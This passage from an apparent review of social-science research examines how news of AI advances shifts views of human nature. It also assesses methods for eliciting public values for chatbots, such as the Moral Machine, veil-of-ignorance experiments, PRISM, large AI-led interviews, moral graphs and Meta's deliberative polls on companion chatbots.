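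Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, got a partly conflicting result from 920 participants in China. In the second of three experiments, 350 people read either that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency or that robots were still primitive. Those who read about capable robots rated agency as less essential to humans, at 4.85 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of feelings hardly differed between the two groups. Ratings therefore fell for shared traits but not for distinctive ones, the reverse of what Santoro and Monin found.

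Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies listed abilities, such as computation, that people had long been used to sharing with machines. This is only partly convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list of shared abilities also included communicating and using logic. Xu and colleagues add that both groups in their study read about robots, which may have kept the ratings of feelings high in both.

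The scale itself could explain the change in ratings more simply. It ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", so someone who had just learnt that robots can plan might rate planning closer to the robot end without thinking it any less important to people. Xu and colleagues attribute the change to a threatened sense of human distinctiveness, but in this experiment that threat accounted for only about a fifth of the change.

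### When a machine seems to have feelings

People may also respond to a humanlike machine by thinking less of one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, explain this by assimilation, in which judgements of two things move closer together because the things seem alike. People think even an impressive robot has less of a mind than a human does. If they come to see the two as similar, they think more highly of the robot and less highly of humans.

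In the first of five studies, 195 people watched a clip of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind. Then, in what looked like a separate survey, both groups considered whether an employer should replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsule rooms, or track their every movement with a wristband. Most people in both groups were unenthusiastic, but watching the robot dance slightly increased support, which averaged 3.04 out of 7 in that group and 2.64 in the parkour group.

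Kim and McGill then asked which ability mattered. They had 651 people read about one of three invented medical programs: a therapist that responds to emotions, a diagnostic system that analyses scans and records, or a simple tool for summarising surveys. Participants then rated human beings in general on descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average dehumanisation score was 3.12 out of 7 among those who read about the therapist, 2.92 for the diagnostic system and 2.86 for the survey tool. Only the program that seemed to understand feelings lowered people's view of humans, since the small difference between the other two could easily be chance.

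The last two studies involved real choices. In one, 280 people read an article saying either that AI can now offer real emotional support or that it can't. On a scale from 0 for a mindless object to 100 for a fully mature human, readers of the first article rated an ordinary person 78, and readers of the second 83. Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they would like to win. In the first group, 65 per cent chose Amazon's card, compared with 52 per cent in the second. The other study described a customer-service assistant to 331 people and let them give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for service staff. Of those told the assistant could respond to emotions, 37 per cent gave the money away, compared with 50 per cent of those told it could not.

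Neither of these studies had a neutral comparison, so the gaps are hard to interpret. The article on AI's limits praised human empathy, so it may have raised readers' opinion of people without the other article lowering it. The less emotional assistant was described as preparing a summary for a human operator, which may simply have reminded readers that there was an operator to be generous to. The experiment with the medical programs did have a neutral comparison, and its effect was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is probably real, but these experiments don't show how long it lasts.

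The effect can also reverse. In the second study, 451 people watched the same clips of Atlas, and half of them also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. The dancing robot led to more dehumanisation than the parkour robot among people who hadn't read this (3.32 against 2.99), but less among those who had (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill think the extraordinary eyesight put the robot outside the human category, so people judged humans by contrast with it. They compare this to how people rate themselves as more athletic after thinking of a retired racing driver, but less athletic after thinking of Michael Jordan.

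### How both findings can hold

Santoro and Monin asked which traits define a human being, while Kim and McGill asked how far people see such traits in one another. Someone can become more certain that feeling makes us human and still see slightly less of it in a stranger on a helpline.

The machines also differed. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI when most people thought it could calculate but not feel, so it served as a contrast to humans, much like the robot with X-ray vision. In Kim and McGill's work, people's view of humans fell only when the machines seemed emotional. If this explanation is right, the contrast should weaken as chatbots become warmer. Researchers could test this by asking the same readers both sets of questions.

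Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found a similar split within one group. After exposure to these models, people rated their own minds more highly but saw mental abilities as less unique to humans. According to a summary by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, 133 people answered before and after reading examples of ChatGPT handling difficult questions. People may defend their own minds while conceding that humans in general are less special, although some people answer differently the second time regardless of what they read.

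The teenagers Pan and colleagues surveyed fit the assimilation account only in part. Those who used AI more credited it with more purpose and feeling, but they didn't rate humans any lower. Those inclined to see minds in things like the wind did rate humans lower. The survey took place at one time, so it can't show what caused what. Its measure of AI use also included unlocking a phone with one's face.

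Kim and McGill's results raise the possibility that a companion chatbot's "I care about you" affects people other than the man who reads it. If a warm machine makes human beings seem slightly more mechanical to him, he may treat his daughter or the woman who answers the phone at his bank worse. But a few minutes with an unfamiliar robot are weak evidence of what happens after months of evenings with a familiar chatbot.

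### What experts expect to change

These experiments don't show which abilities people are afraid of losing. In January 2025, Elon University asked experts, not the public, how AI would affect the experience of being human over the next decade. One reply, Imagining the Digital Future's *By 2035 supernormal stimuli engineered to trigger humans* (2025), warns that artificial experiences could override people's natural drives and relationships unless developers and regulators take care. In another essay on the same site, Raad expects creativity, empathy, critical thinking and deep personal connections to survive, but says people will have to make an effort to remain themselves.

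The experts were forecasting, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public wants protected. Someone may expect handwriting to disappear and not mind. Their answers do show how much a fixed list can leave out, since neither creativity nor critical thinking is among Santoro and Monin's ten distinctive traits.

### What the briefing can do to the answers

Suppose the convenor opens her citizens' assembly with a talk on recent advances in AI, then asks members what is essential to a human life. If the AI Effect still holds, they will rate relationships and morality higher than they would have without the talk. She will then report that the public considers relationships essential, and readers won't know how much the talk raised the ratings.

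This isn't necessarily a fault, because learning that a machine can write a letter of condolence is a good reason to think harder about what such letters are for. But if members rate relationships differently merely because they were asked after the talk instead of before it, and can't say why, the report's findings partly reflect the schedule.

The control group in a deliberative poll doesn't solve this problem if it gets neither the briefing nor the discussion, because the comparison then shows their combined effect. To separate the two effects, the convenor would need another group that reads the briefing but doesn't take part in the discussion.

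How a briefing describes the technology can matter too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 American adults either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far the models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the others. The result held nine months later with 604 new participants. In that second study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So a convenor who avoids talk of companions and explains how the models work may still influence how people use a chatbot.

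Stone, by contrast, varied whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors and found no effect on how much of a mind people attributed to language models. A video that presents a model as a social companion probably has more influence than a passing metaphor. If so, the convenor should worry more about opening her briefing with a company's film of a grateful user than about saying that a chatbot "thinks". Neither experiment involved deliberation, though, and the film's influence may fade when people argue about it over a weekend.

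Asking about values before the briefing would help, but perhaps not much. Santoro and Monin produced their effect just by mentioning that AI was advancing, and an invitation to an assembly on AI may have the same effect. Monin thinks the constant news about AI is probably already having this effect outside the laboratory. If he is right, even people who have just read about trees are no longer an unaffected baseline.

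As a better precaution, the convenor could draw lots so that half the tables discuss what matters in their lives before hearing about AI and the other half afterwards, then publish both sets of answers. If both halves want the same rules for the companion chatbot, the order probably made little difference to the recommendation. If they don't, whoever receives the report should know that before turning the recommendation into a rule.

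## How can values be drawn out of individuals?

The convenor also has to decide what to ask people to do. Researchers have had people click on one of two pictures, pick a rule for a game, rate a chatbot's replies, answer a survey or talk about what matters to them. Clicking takes seconds, so millions of people will do it, but a click doesn't record their reasons. An interview can bring out those reasons, but someone then has to interpret them, and in the largest recent projects a language model does much of the interpreting.

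### Choosing who dies in a crash

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, decide whom a driverless car will kill when it is about to crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors judged 13 crashes per session. In each crash, the car could stay on course or swerve, and the two groups of possible victims differed in several ways, such as number, age, and whether they were crossing legally. The site drew on about 26 million possible crashes. Because the details varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each of nine factors mattered on average, a technique called conjoint analysis. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so when the car had to kill one group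 or the other, users saved the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French ties. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where the preference for saving humans over pets was also weaker. Users from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save characters of high social status.

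The sample consists of people who came across a popular website and decided to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not match any country's population, though they think it resembles the people likely to buy driverless cars first.

A more serious objection is that the game didn't let players choose to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the game had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean anyone wanted cars to decide by race.

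In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the equal option was more attractive because the other two contained the word "kill". They also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who, after judging their 13 crashes, had set a slider for each factor and could leave the slider in the middle to show that the factor shouldn't count. These players still wanted cars to favour the young, but no longer wanted them to favour people of high status.

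The two methods therefore disagree about age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and old people equally. The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each one started where the player's own clicks implied, and people often stay near a starting point. Both sides found, however, that people's clicks showed a bias about status that they did not endorse when they could say so. This matters for chatbots too, because the raters who help to train them often face forced choices. For example, a rater who has to pick the better of two declarations of affection can't say that a chatbot shouldn't make either.

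### Choosing without knowing your place

People may also choose whatever rule suits them. Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is meant to prevent this by having people choose before they know their own place in society. Gabriel had considered it as one way to find principles for AI, and he was among the researchers who tried it out in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies.

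Participants believed they were in a group of four people harvesting trees for a small bonus, though the other three were computer programs. Some fields had many trees and others few. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the fields with many trees, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

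In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high among those who didn't know their field. For example, if half of those who knew their field had chosen that rule, about 72 per cent of those who didn't know would have chosen it. The researchers then gave everyone a new field at random and asked again. Among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now lose money by it, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known.

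Participants also explained their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent. This suggests that they weren't just protecting themselves against getting a bad field. But they gave their reasons after choosing, and some may have mentioned fairness because it sounds respectable.

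The veil made a clear difference in four of the five studies. In the other, participants saw charts of the results but the rules were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. With just 235 participants, that study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Weidinger and colleagues think people need a description in words before they reason morally about a rule. The word "disadvantaged" may also have accounted for part of the effect, in which case whoever words the rules has considerable influence over the choice.

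The main limitation is that participants had only two rules to choose from, so they couldn't pick a compromise, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then collecting as much as possible, which people in some earlier experiments had favoured. The method is also better suited to questions about who gets help than to questions about what a chatbot should say. The convenor could ask people to imagine they might turn out to be the lonely man, his daughter or a neighbour when they choose a rule for companion chatbots, but she can't make them forget whether they are lonely themselves.

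### Rating replies in a real conversation

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants choose the subject. At the end of 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model, then had up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the model they rated highest, and afterwards explained what had been good or bad.

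Unlike a choice between two answers, a slider records how strongly someone prefers one. The dataset also links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see whose preferences a model would be learning. People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about, but every common topic drew a mix of people.

In the survey, participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of such qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it matters that a model is aligned with values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Many people don't much care whether a chatbot shares their values, which is relevant to any company that wants to offer one that does.

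People's survey answers were also only weakly related to what they said had mattered in their conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. Still, the gap resembles the one between the lonely man's poll answer and the reply he ranked first.

The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, which left little room to treat a controversial subject well. Ratings are also hard to combine, because one person's 70 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 90. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI avoided some of this problem by having people rank the answers.

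### Asking the world repeatedly

Repeating a survey can show whether opinions change. The Collective Intelligence Project does this with its Global Dialogues, and devoted the sixth round to AI agents, systems that can make bookings, move money or negotiate for a user. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports answers from more than a thousand participants. About eight in ten wanted an agent to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if that made it slower. Among people who use AI every day at work, 94 per cent wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. And 38 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, a result that has stayed steady from round to round.

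The question about permission is better than most because it includes a drawback, which is that the agent would be slower. But it doesn't specify how much slower, and somebody who would gladly confirm one bank transfer might give up after twenty requests in an afternoon. Hardly any participants had let an AI handle their money, so they were guessing what they would want. Their answers also don't show why someone wants to be asked. Better software would satisfy a person who wants to be asked because today's agents make mistakes, but not one who values being in charge of his own affairs.

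The regional results are less certain. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that 31.9 per cent of people in Asia trust AI companies and fewer trust government, while in Europe more people trust government than AI companies. The round included about a thousand people worldwide, so there may have been few from each region, and the project's summary does not explain how it recruited them or how many came from each region.

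### Interviewing 80,508 people in a week

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Interviewing so many people used to be too slow, but a version of Claude conducted these interviews. Anthropic had tried it on 1,250 professionals before inviting everyone with a Claude account to take part in December 2025.

The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions, along with follow-up questions based on their answers. It asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. Many began by talking about getting more work done, but when the interviewer asked why they wanted this, they talked about life outside work. One office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A survey would probably have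 recorded, correctly, that this person wanted efficiency, but missed the reason they wanted it.

Claude then classified each interview under one main hope. The most common were doing better work (18.8 per cent), personal growth and wellbeing (13.7 per cent) and help with organising life (13.5 per cent). An interview could be classified under several worries. The most common were that AI is unreliable (26.7 per cent), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent) and that people will lose control over their own decisions (21.9 per cent).

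The interviews also revealed mixed feelings that a yes-or-no question about companion chatbots would have hidden. Sixteen per cent of interviewees mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI, and 12 per cent mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. Those who valued the support were about three times as likely as others to fear the dependence. A user in South Korea described turning to Claude when a friendship became strained, and losing the friend.

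Anthropic itself names two weaknesses. The participants were active users who already found Claude worth their time, and the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Claude also conducted the interviews, sorted them and found the quotations, which researchers checked before publication. If Claude tends to misread a wish for more free time as a wish for better work, for example, that would affect thousands of interviews in the same way. The large sample wouldn't correct this, because interviewing more people reduces random errors but not errors in one direction.

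A second study shows how far AI users' views differ from the public's. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population. Of those who use AI every day at work, 54 per cent worried that people would lose their jobs to it, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't use it at all. Users were also less worried about becoming unable to think for themselves. When respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom. A convenor who interviewed only users of companion chatbots might therefore miss what most people hope for from AI.

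### From an interview to a moral graph

Interviews give a developer thousands of different answers but no way to choose between them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, a method for both collecting values and deciding which should guide a model. OpenAI's grant programme supported the method's development.

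They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a standard that someone uses in making choices and cares about for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant in which to meet an old friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects something you value, whereas needing the restaurant to be open does not.

They tried the method on 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and politics. It works as follows:

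1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from somebody asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks about a choice from their own life, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
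3. The chatbot writes a "values card", which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. Software merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant reads three and judges whether the character became wiser.
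5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old card to the new one. The cards that do best in a given context are the ones a model should follow there.

Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card, and the typical participant finished in 15 minutes. The graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on it, so the trial shows what people thought of the process but not how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave.

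The cards are much more specific than words like "honesty". Two people may both value honesty, but one may attend to how strong the evidence for a claim is and the other to whether the speaker's words match their feelings. That difference would affect whether a chatbot should say "I care about you".

But an interviewer that writes the card can also leave out part of what the person said. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a conversation with a woman who began by calling abortion murder. Asked about her own life, she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and how her faith had changed since. The chatbot's card said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card was about her own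 values and would not guide conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to guide a model that other people will use. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but it was recorded without that condition.

### Three cards and a few votes

Suppose ten people go through these steps for the companion chatbot. Six produce a card called Comfort, which directs attention to words that make a lonely user feel better tonight. Three produce Honest Comfort, which directs attention to words that are both comforting and true. One produces Company, which directs attention to any mention of a person the user could ring. If the convenor only counted cards, Comfort would win.

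Five participants then read a story about someone who moves from Comfort to Honest Comfort, and four say the character became wiser. Five read about a move from Honest Comfort to Company, and three say the same. Both moves have a majority, so one arrow goes from Comfort to Honest Comfort and another from Honest Comfort to Company.

To rank the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Imagine a visitor who wanders around the graph. At each card she usually follows an arrow (85 per cent of the time in the standard version) and otherwise jumps to a card at random. If no arrow leads out of a card, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of her time that she spends there:

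- Comfort: 0.18
- Honest Comfort: 0.34
- Company: 0.47

Company wins, even though only one person proposed it and nobody compared it directly with Comfort. It benefits from the vote for Honest Comfort as well as its own vote.

Suppose one of the three people who approved the move to Company had said no. The second arrow would disappear and Honest Comfort would win with 0.48, against 0.26 for each of the other two, so a single vote would have changed what the chatbot should do. A real trial has more voters, but perhaps not many for each arrow. If 500 people judge three stories each, they make 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 on average for each of the 100 arrows.

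The graph clearly does something other than count supporters. It is harder to say whether it finds wiser values, because each arrow is itself a majority vote, though on a different question. The main evidence that Klingefjord and colleagues offer concerns a card called Informed Autonomy. It was the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, whom the researchers treat as having relevant experience. As more people's judgements came in, the card rose to the top of the PageRank scores, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This is consistent with the method recognising experience, but it is one card in one scenario, and the card came from only 22 per cent of the 60 conversations with these participants. The other conversations drew on the same experience and produced 19 different cards.

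Another problem is that GPT-4 writes the stories to make the move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. In the homework scenario, participants agreed that sparking a child's curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline. In the accompanying story, a character realises that curiosity can drive achievement better than discipline alone. A psychologist could test that claim about children, but a vote can't show that it is true.

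After seeing one card that others had judged wiser than theirs and one judged less wise, 89 per cent of participants thought their own had ended up in a fair place. This is some evidence that the ranking is sound, because people who accept being outranked are doing more than defending their own side. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-4 had also written equally persuasive stories for the opposite moves and participants had rejected them. If they also approved a well-told move from Company back to Comfort, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's skill as a storyteller.

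### What people can't say alone

In all of these methods, each person answers alone. Moral graph elicitation comes closest to an exchange, because participants consider values that other people have put forward, and 70 per cent said they had learnt something about the values of others. But they read about each value in a story written by GPT-4, and they can't question the person who put it forward.

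In the example, the six people who chose Comfort never meet the one who chose Company. Perhaps he spent a year talking to a chatbot every night and stopped ringing his brother. If he told them so, some might change their minds. One of them might answer that she has no brother to ring and that the chatbot helps her get through the winter, which might change his mind. The convenor can't work out how their views would change by interviewing each person more thoroughly, because they haven't yet heard the reasons that would change their minds. She would have to bring them together, let them talk, and ask them again.

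## What do representative samples conclude after discussion?

A deliberative poll does this with several hundred people at once. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised it to find out what the public would think about an issue with the time and information to consider it properly. His centre ran more than 50 in person between 1990 and 2017, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Stanford has since moved the discussions online. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored several, including one in October 2023 that asked people in four countries how humanlike a chatbot should be.

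### How a deliberative poll works

1. A polling firm surveys a large sample of the public. People rate each proposal, usually from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), and say whether they would join a discussion.
2. The researchers invite a random share of those who say yes. The others become the control group, who get no briefing and no discussion.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
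4. Participants discuss the proposals by video in randomly chosen groups of about ten.
5. Each group writes and ranks questions, and experts with competing views answer them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and controls take the survey again.
7. The researchers subtract the change among the controls from the change among the participants.

Software moderates the discussions on Stanford's platform. It gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, privately nudges people who have said little, and can suggest an argument the group has neglected. Automated moderation doesn't seem to distort the results. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

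For example, one proposal from 2023 would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to direct the conversation and offer the greatest possible support, but only if the user is informed. German participants' average rating rose from 7.02 to 7.42, while the German controls' average fell from 6.82 to 6.60 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Subtracting the controls' change of -0.22 from the participants' change of 0.40 gives an estimated effect of 0.62 points from taking part, about a third of which comes from the fall in the controls' rating.

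In Brazil, participants' ratings of the same proposal rose by 0.48, but ratings in the control group, which had no discussion, rose by 0.49. Without that control group, the organisers would have credited the discussion for the rise. News may have moved both groups, and Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that people may also reconsider their views just because a survey asked about them.

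### Who took part in 2023

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The researchers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as controls. The forum had 1,545 participants (336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States), and 1,108 controls completed the second survey. It was effectively four separate polls, because each country deliberated on its own and in its own language.

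YouGov weighted the answers so that each group matched its country in age, sex and education, but weighting doesn't remove self-selection. Two-thirds of the people YouGov interviewed didn't want to take part, and six in ten of those invited stayed away. Those who came may have been unusually curious about AI. About 60 per cent had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. Chang and colleagues are therefore too confident in concluding that the results apply to the general population.

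The uneven turnout also makes the random assignment less reliable. Of the controls, who only had to fill in another survey, 74 per cent did so, while only 39 per cent of the invited group gave up a weekend to attend. The two groups still had similar opinions at the start in three of the countries, but in Germany they differed on 13 of 36 proposals. The researchers could have avoided much of this problem by giving the second survey to everyone they had invited, including those who didn't come.

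### How humanlike should a chatbot be?

These are the percentages of participants in favour of each proposal, before and after the discussion:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
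| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Use emotional cues to offer support, if the user is informed | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Draw out the user's deepest thoughts and feelings, if the user is informed | 63.6 → 71.2 | 55.5 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 56.4 |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
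| Any use the user likes, including romance, if the user is informed | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Any use within the law, whether or not the user is informed | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

People were divided about humanlike chatbots in general, but much less divided when told whether the user would be informed. After the discussion, a majority in every country accepted a chatbot that is as humanlike as possible if the user is informed, and 64 to 79 per cent opposed a humanlike chatbot if the user is not informed.

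Opinion changed most in Spain, where support for humanlike chatbots rose by 16 points, partly because fewer people answered "don't know". Spanish participants' support for the version with an informed user also rose by 0.70 points more than the controls' did. Spain was the only country where that difference was statistically significant.

The percentage in favour can also rise without the average opinion changing much. American support for using emotional cues rose by 6.5 points, but the average rating hardly moved. Opposition also rose slightly, while fewer people gave a middling answer or none. The discussion seems to have helped Americans make up their minds without moving the group as a whole towards either side.

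The wording may have increased support for the emotional proposals. Both mention "the greatest potential support" without mentioning a drawback, such as dependence or what a company might do with someone's deepest thoughts. The briefing gave arguments on both sides, but a participant who remembered only the proposal would have had little reason to oppose it.

### What counts as being informed?

Many answers depended on the user being informed, so it matters how often participants thought a chatbot should identify itself as a chatbot. After discussion, the share who wanted it to do so in every reply fell from 33.6 to 19 per cent in the United States and from 21.6 to 6 per cent in Spain. Support for periodic reminders rose from 27.2 to 37 per cent in the United States and from 29.4 to 43 per cent in Spain.

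After the discussion, telling users once, when they register, was the most popular option in all four countries, chosen by 39 to 49 per cent of participants. At most 5 per cent in any country thought users did not need to be told at all.

Under the most popular rule, the company would tell the lonely man that he is talking to a program when he opens his account, but might not remind him when he is talking to it at one in the morning a year later. If a convenor reported only that the public wants users to be informed, the company could choose either this rule or a reminder every few messages.

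### Friendship and romance

Participants were firmer about romance. After the discussion, between 73 and 78 per cent in each country wanted chatbots trained to stick to friendly companionship, and only about 37 per cent thought informed users should be able to use them however they like, including for romantic relationships.

Yet 63.7 per cent of Brazilian participants also agreed that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. That freedom includes a legal romance between an informed user and a chatbot, but only 37.7 per cent accepted this. So even after a weekend of discussion, at least 26 per cent supported the general freedom without supporting this use of it. A company could quote either 63.7 or 37.7 per cent as the public's view.

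German support for allowing romance rose by 11.5 points, the most of any country. But the German participants started well below the controls, at 3.77 against 4.83 on the ten-point scale, and finished at 4.31, still below them. If they started low partly by chance, some of the rise may just be their ratings returning to normal.

Participants also considered people who use a chatbot to help them court someone. In every country, a majority opposed this if the other person doesn't know about the chatbot, and a majority accepted it if the other person does.

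Majorities in all four countries would therefore accept a chatbot that detects the lonely man's mood and answers warmly, provided he knows what it is and it remains a friend. But the organisers didn't ask whether it may tell him "I care about you", which could mislead him about whether it cares even if he knows he is talking to a program.

### Men, women and age groups

In Brazil, men's support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9 to 62.7 after discussion while women's fell from 52.7 to 48.8, roughly doubling the gap. Chang and colleagues call these figures percentages, but they are probably ratings out of 100, because their average matches the overall mean rating multiplied by ten. American men started about 10 points more favourable than women, and the gap on humanlike chatbots widened to between 13 and 18 points.

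After discussion, American men remained about 20 points more favourable than American women to unrestricted use, including romance. In Spain, the gap on that question narrowed from 19 points to 12 as women moved towards men's position.

Opinions differed more by age in the United States than elsewhere. Before the discussion, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to proposals such as allowing romance with chatbots, and 15 to 20 points more favourable to humanlike chatbots. The discussion narrowed these gaps only slightly. In Germany, people aged 18 to 24 moved further from older people's views on humanlike chatbots. In Spain, people aged 18 to 24 became less willing to allow romance, while everyone else became more willing. But only about 28 Germans and 35 Spaniards were in this age group, so a few people could have produced either result.

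### What moved and what didn't

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty showed a statistically significant difference: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven such differences, so the discussion changed some opinions, but most ratings moved no more than they would have without it.

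Opinion changed most consistently on whether chatbots should use past conversations. Support for using someone's past conversations without telling them fell from 41.6 to 30.2 per cent in Brazil, from 44.9 to 37.9 in Spain and from 43.7 to 34.0 in the United States. In the same three countries, participants became more favourable to a chatbot that uses past conversations if people know about it and can delete them. All six shifts were significantly larger than the controls'. Opinion in Germany moved the same way on both proposals, but not by enough to rule out chance.

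The organisers say that opinions that didn't change matter too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. This is reasonable if the groups discussed those arguments. But the agenda had 38 proposals for one weekend, so the groups may have discussed some for only a few minutes.

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) claims larger changes, with perspectives shifting by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, often towards consensus. But the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot's "hallucination" is (a false or nonsensical output) rose by 20.5 percentage points, so Meta seems to have counted a gain in knowledge as a change of perspective. The largest rise in any country's support for a proposal was 16 points, in Spain.

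The claim about consensus is also doubtful. Goyal and colleagues analysed this forum and a larger one that Meta held in 2022. The controls' answers consistently moved closer together the second time, while the participants' answers moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others.

### From chatbots to agents

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes it as five independent deliberations, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The forum had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and 1,033 controls.

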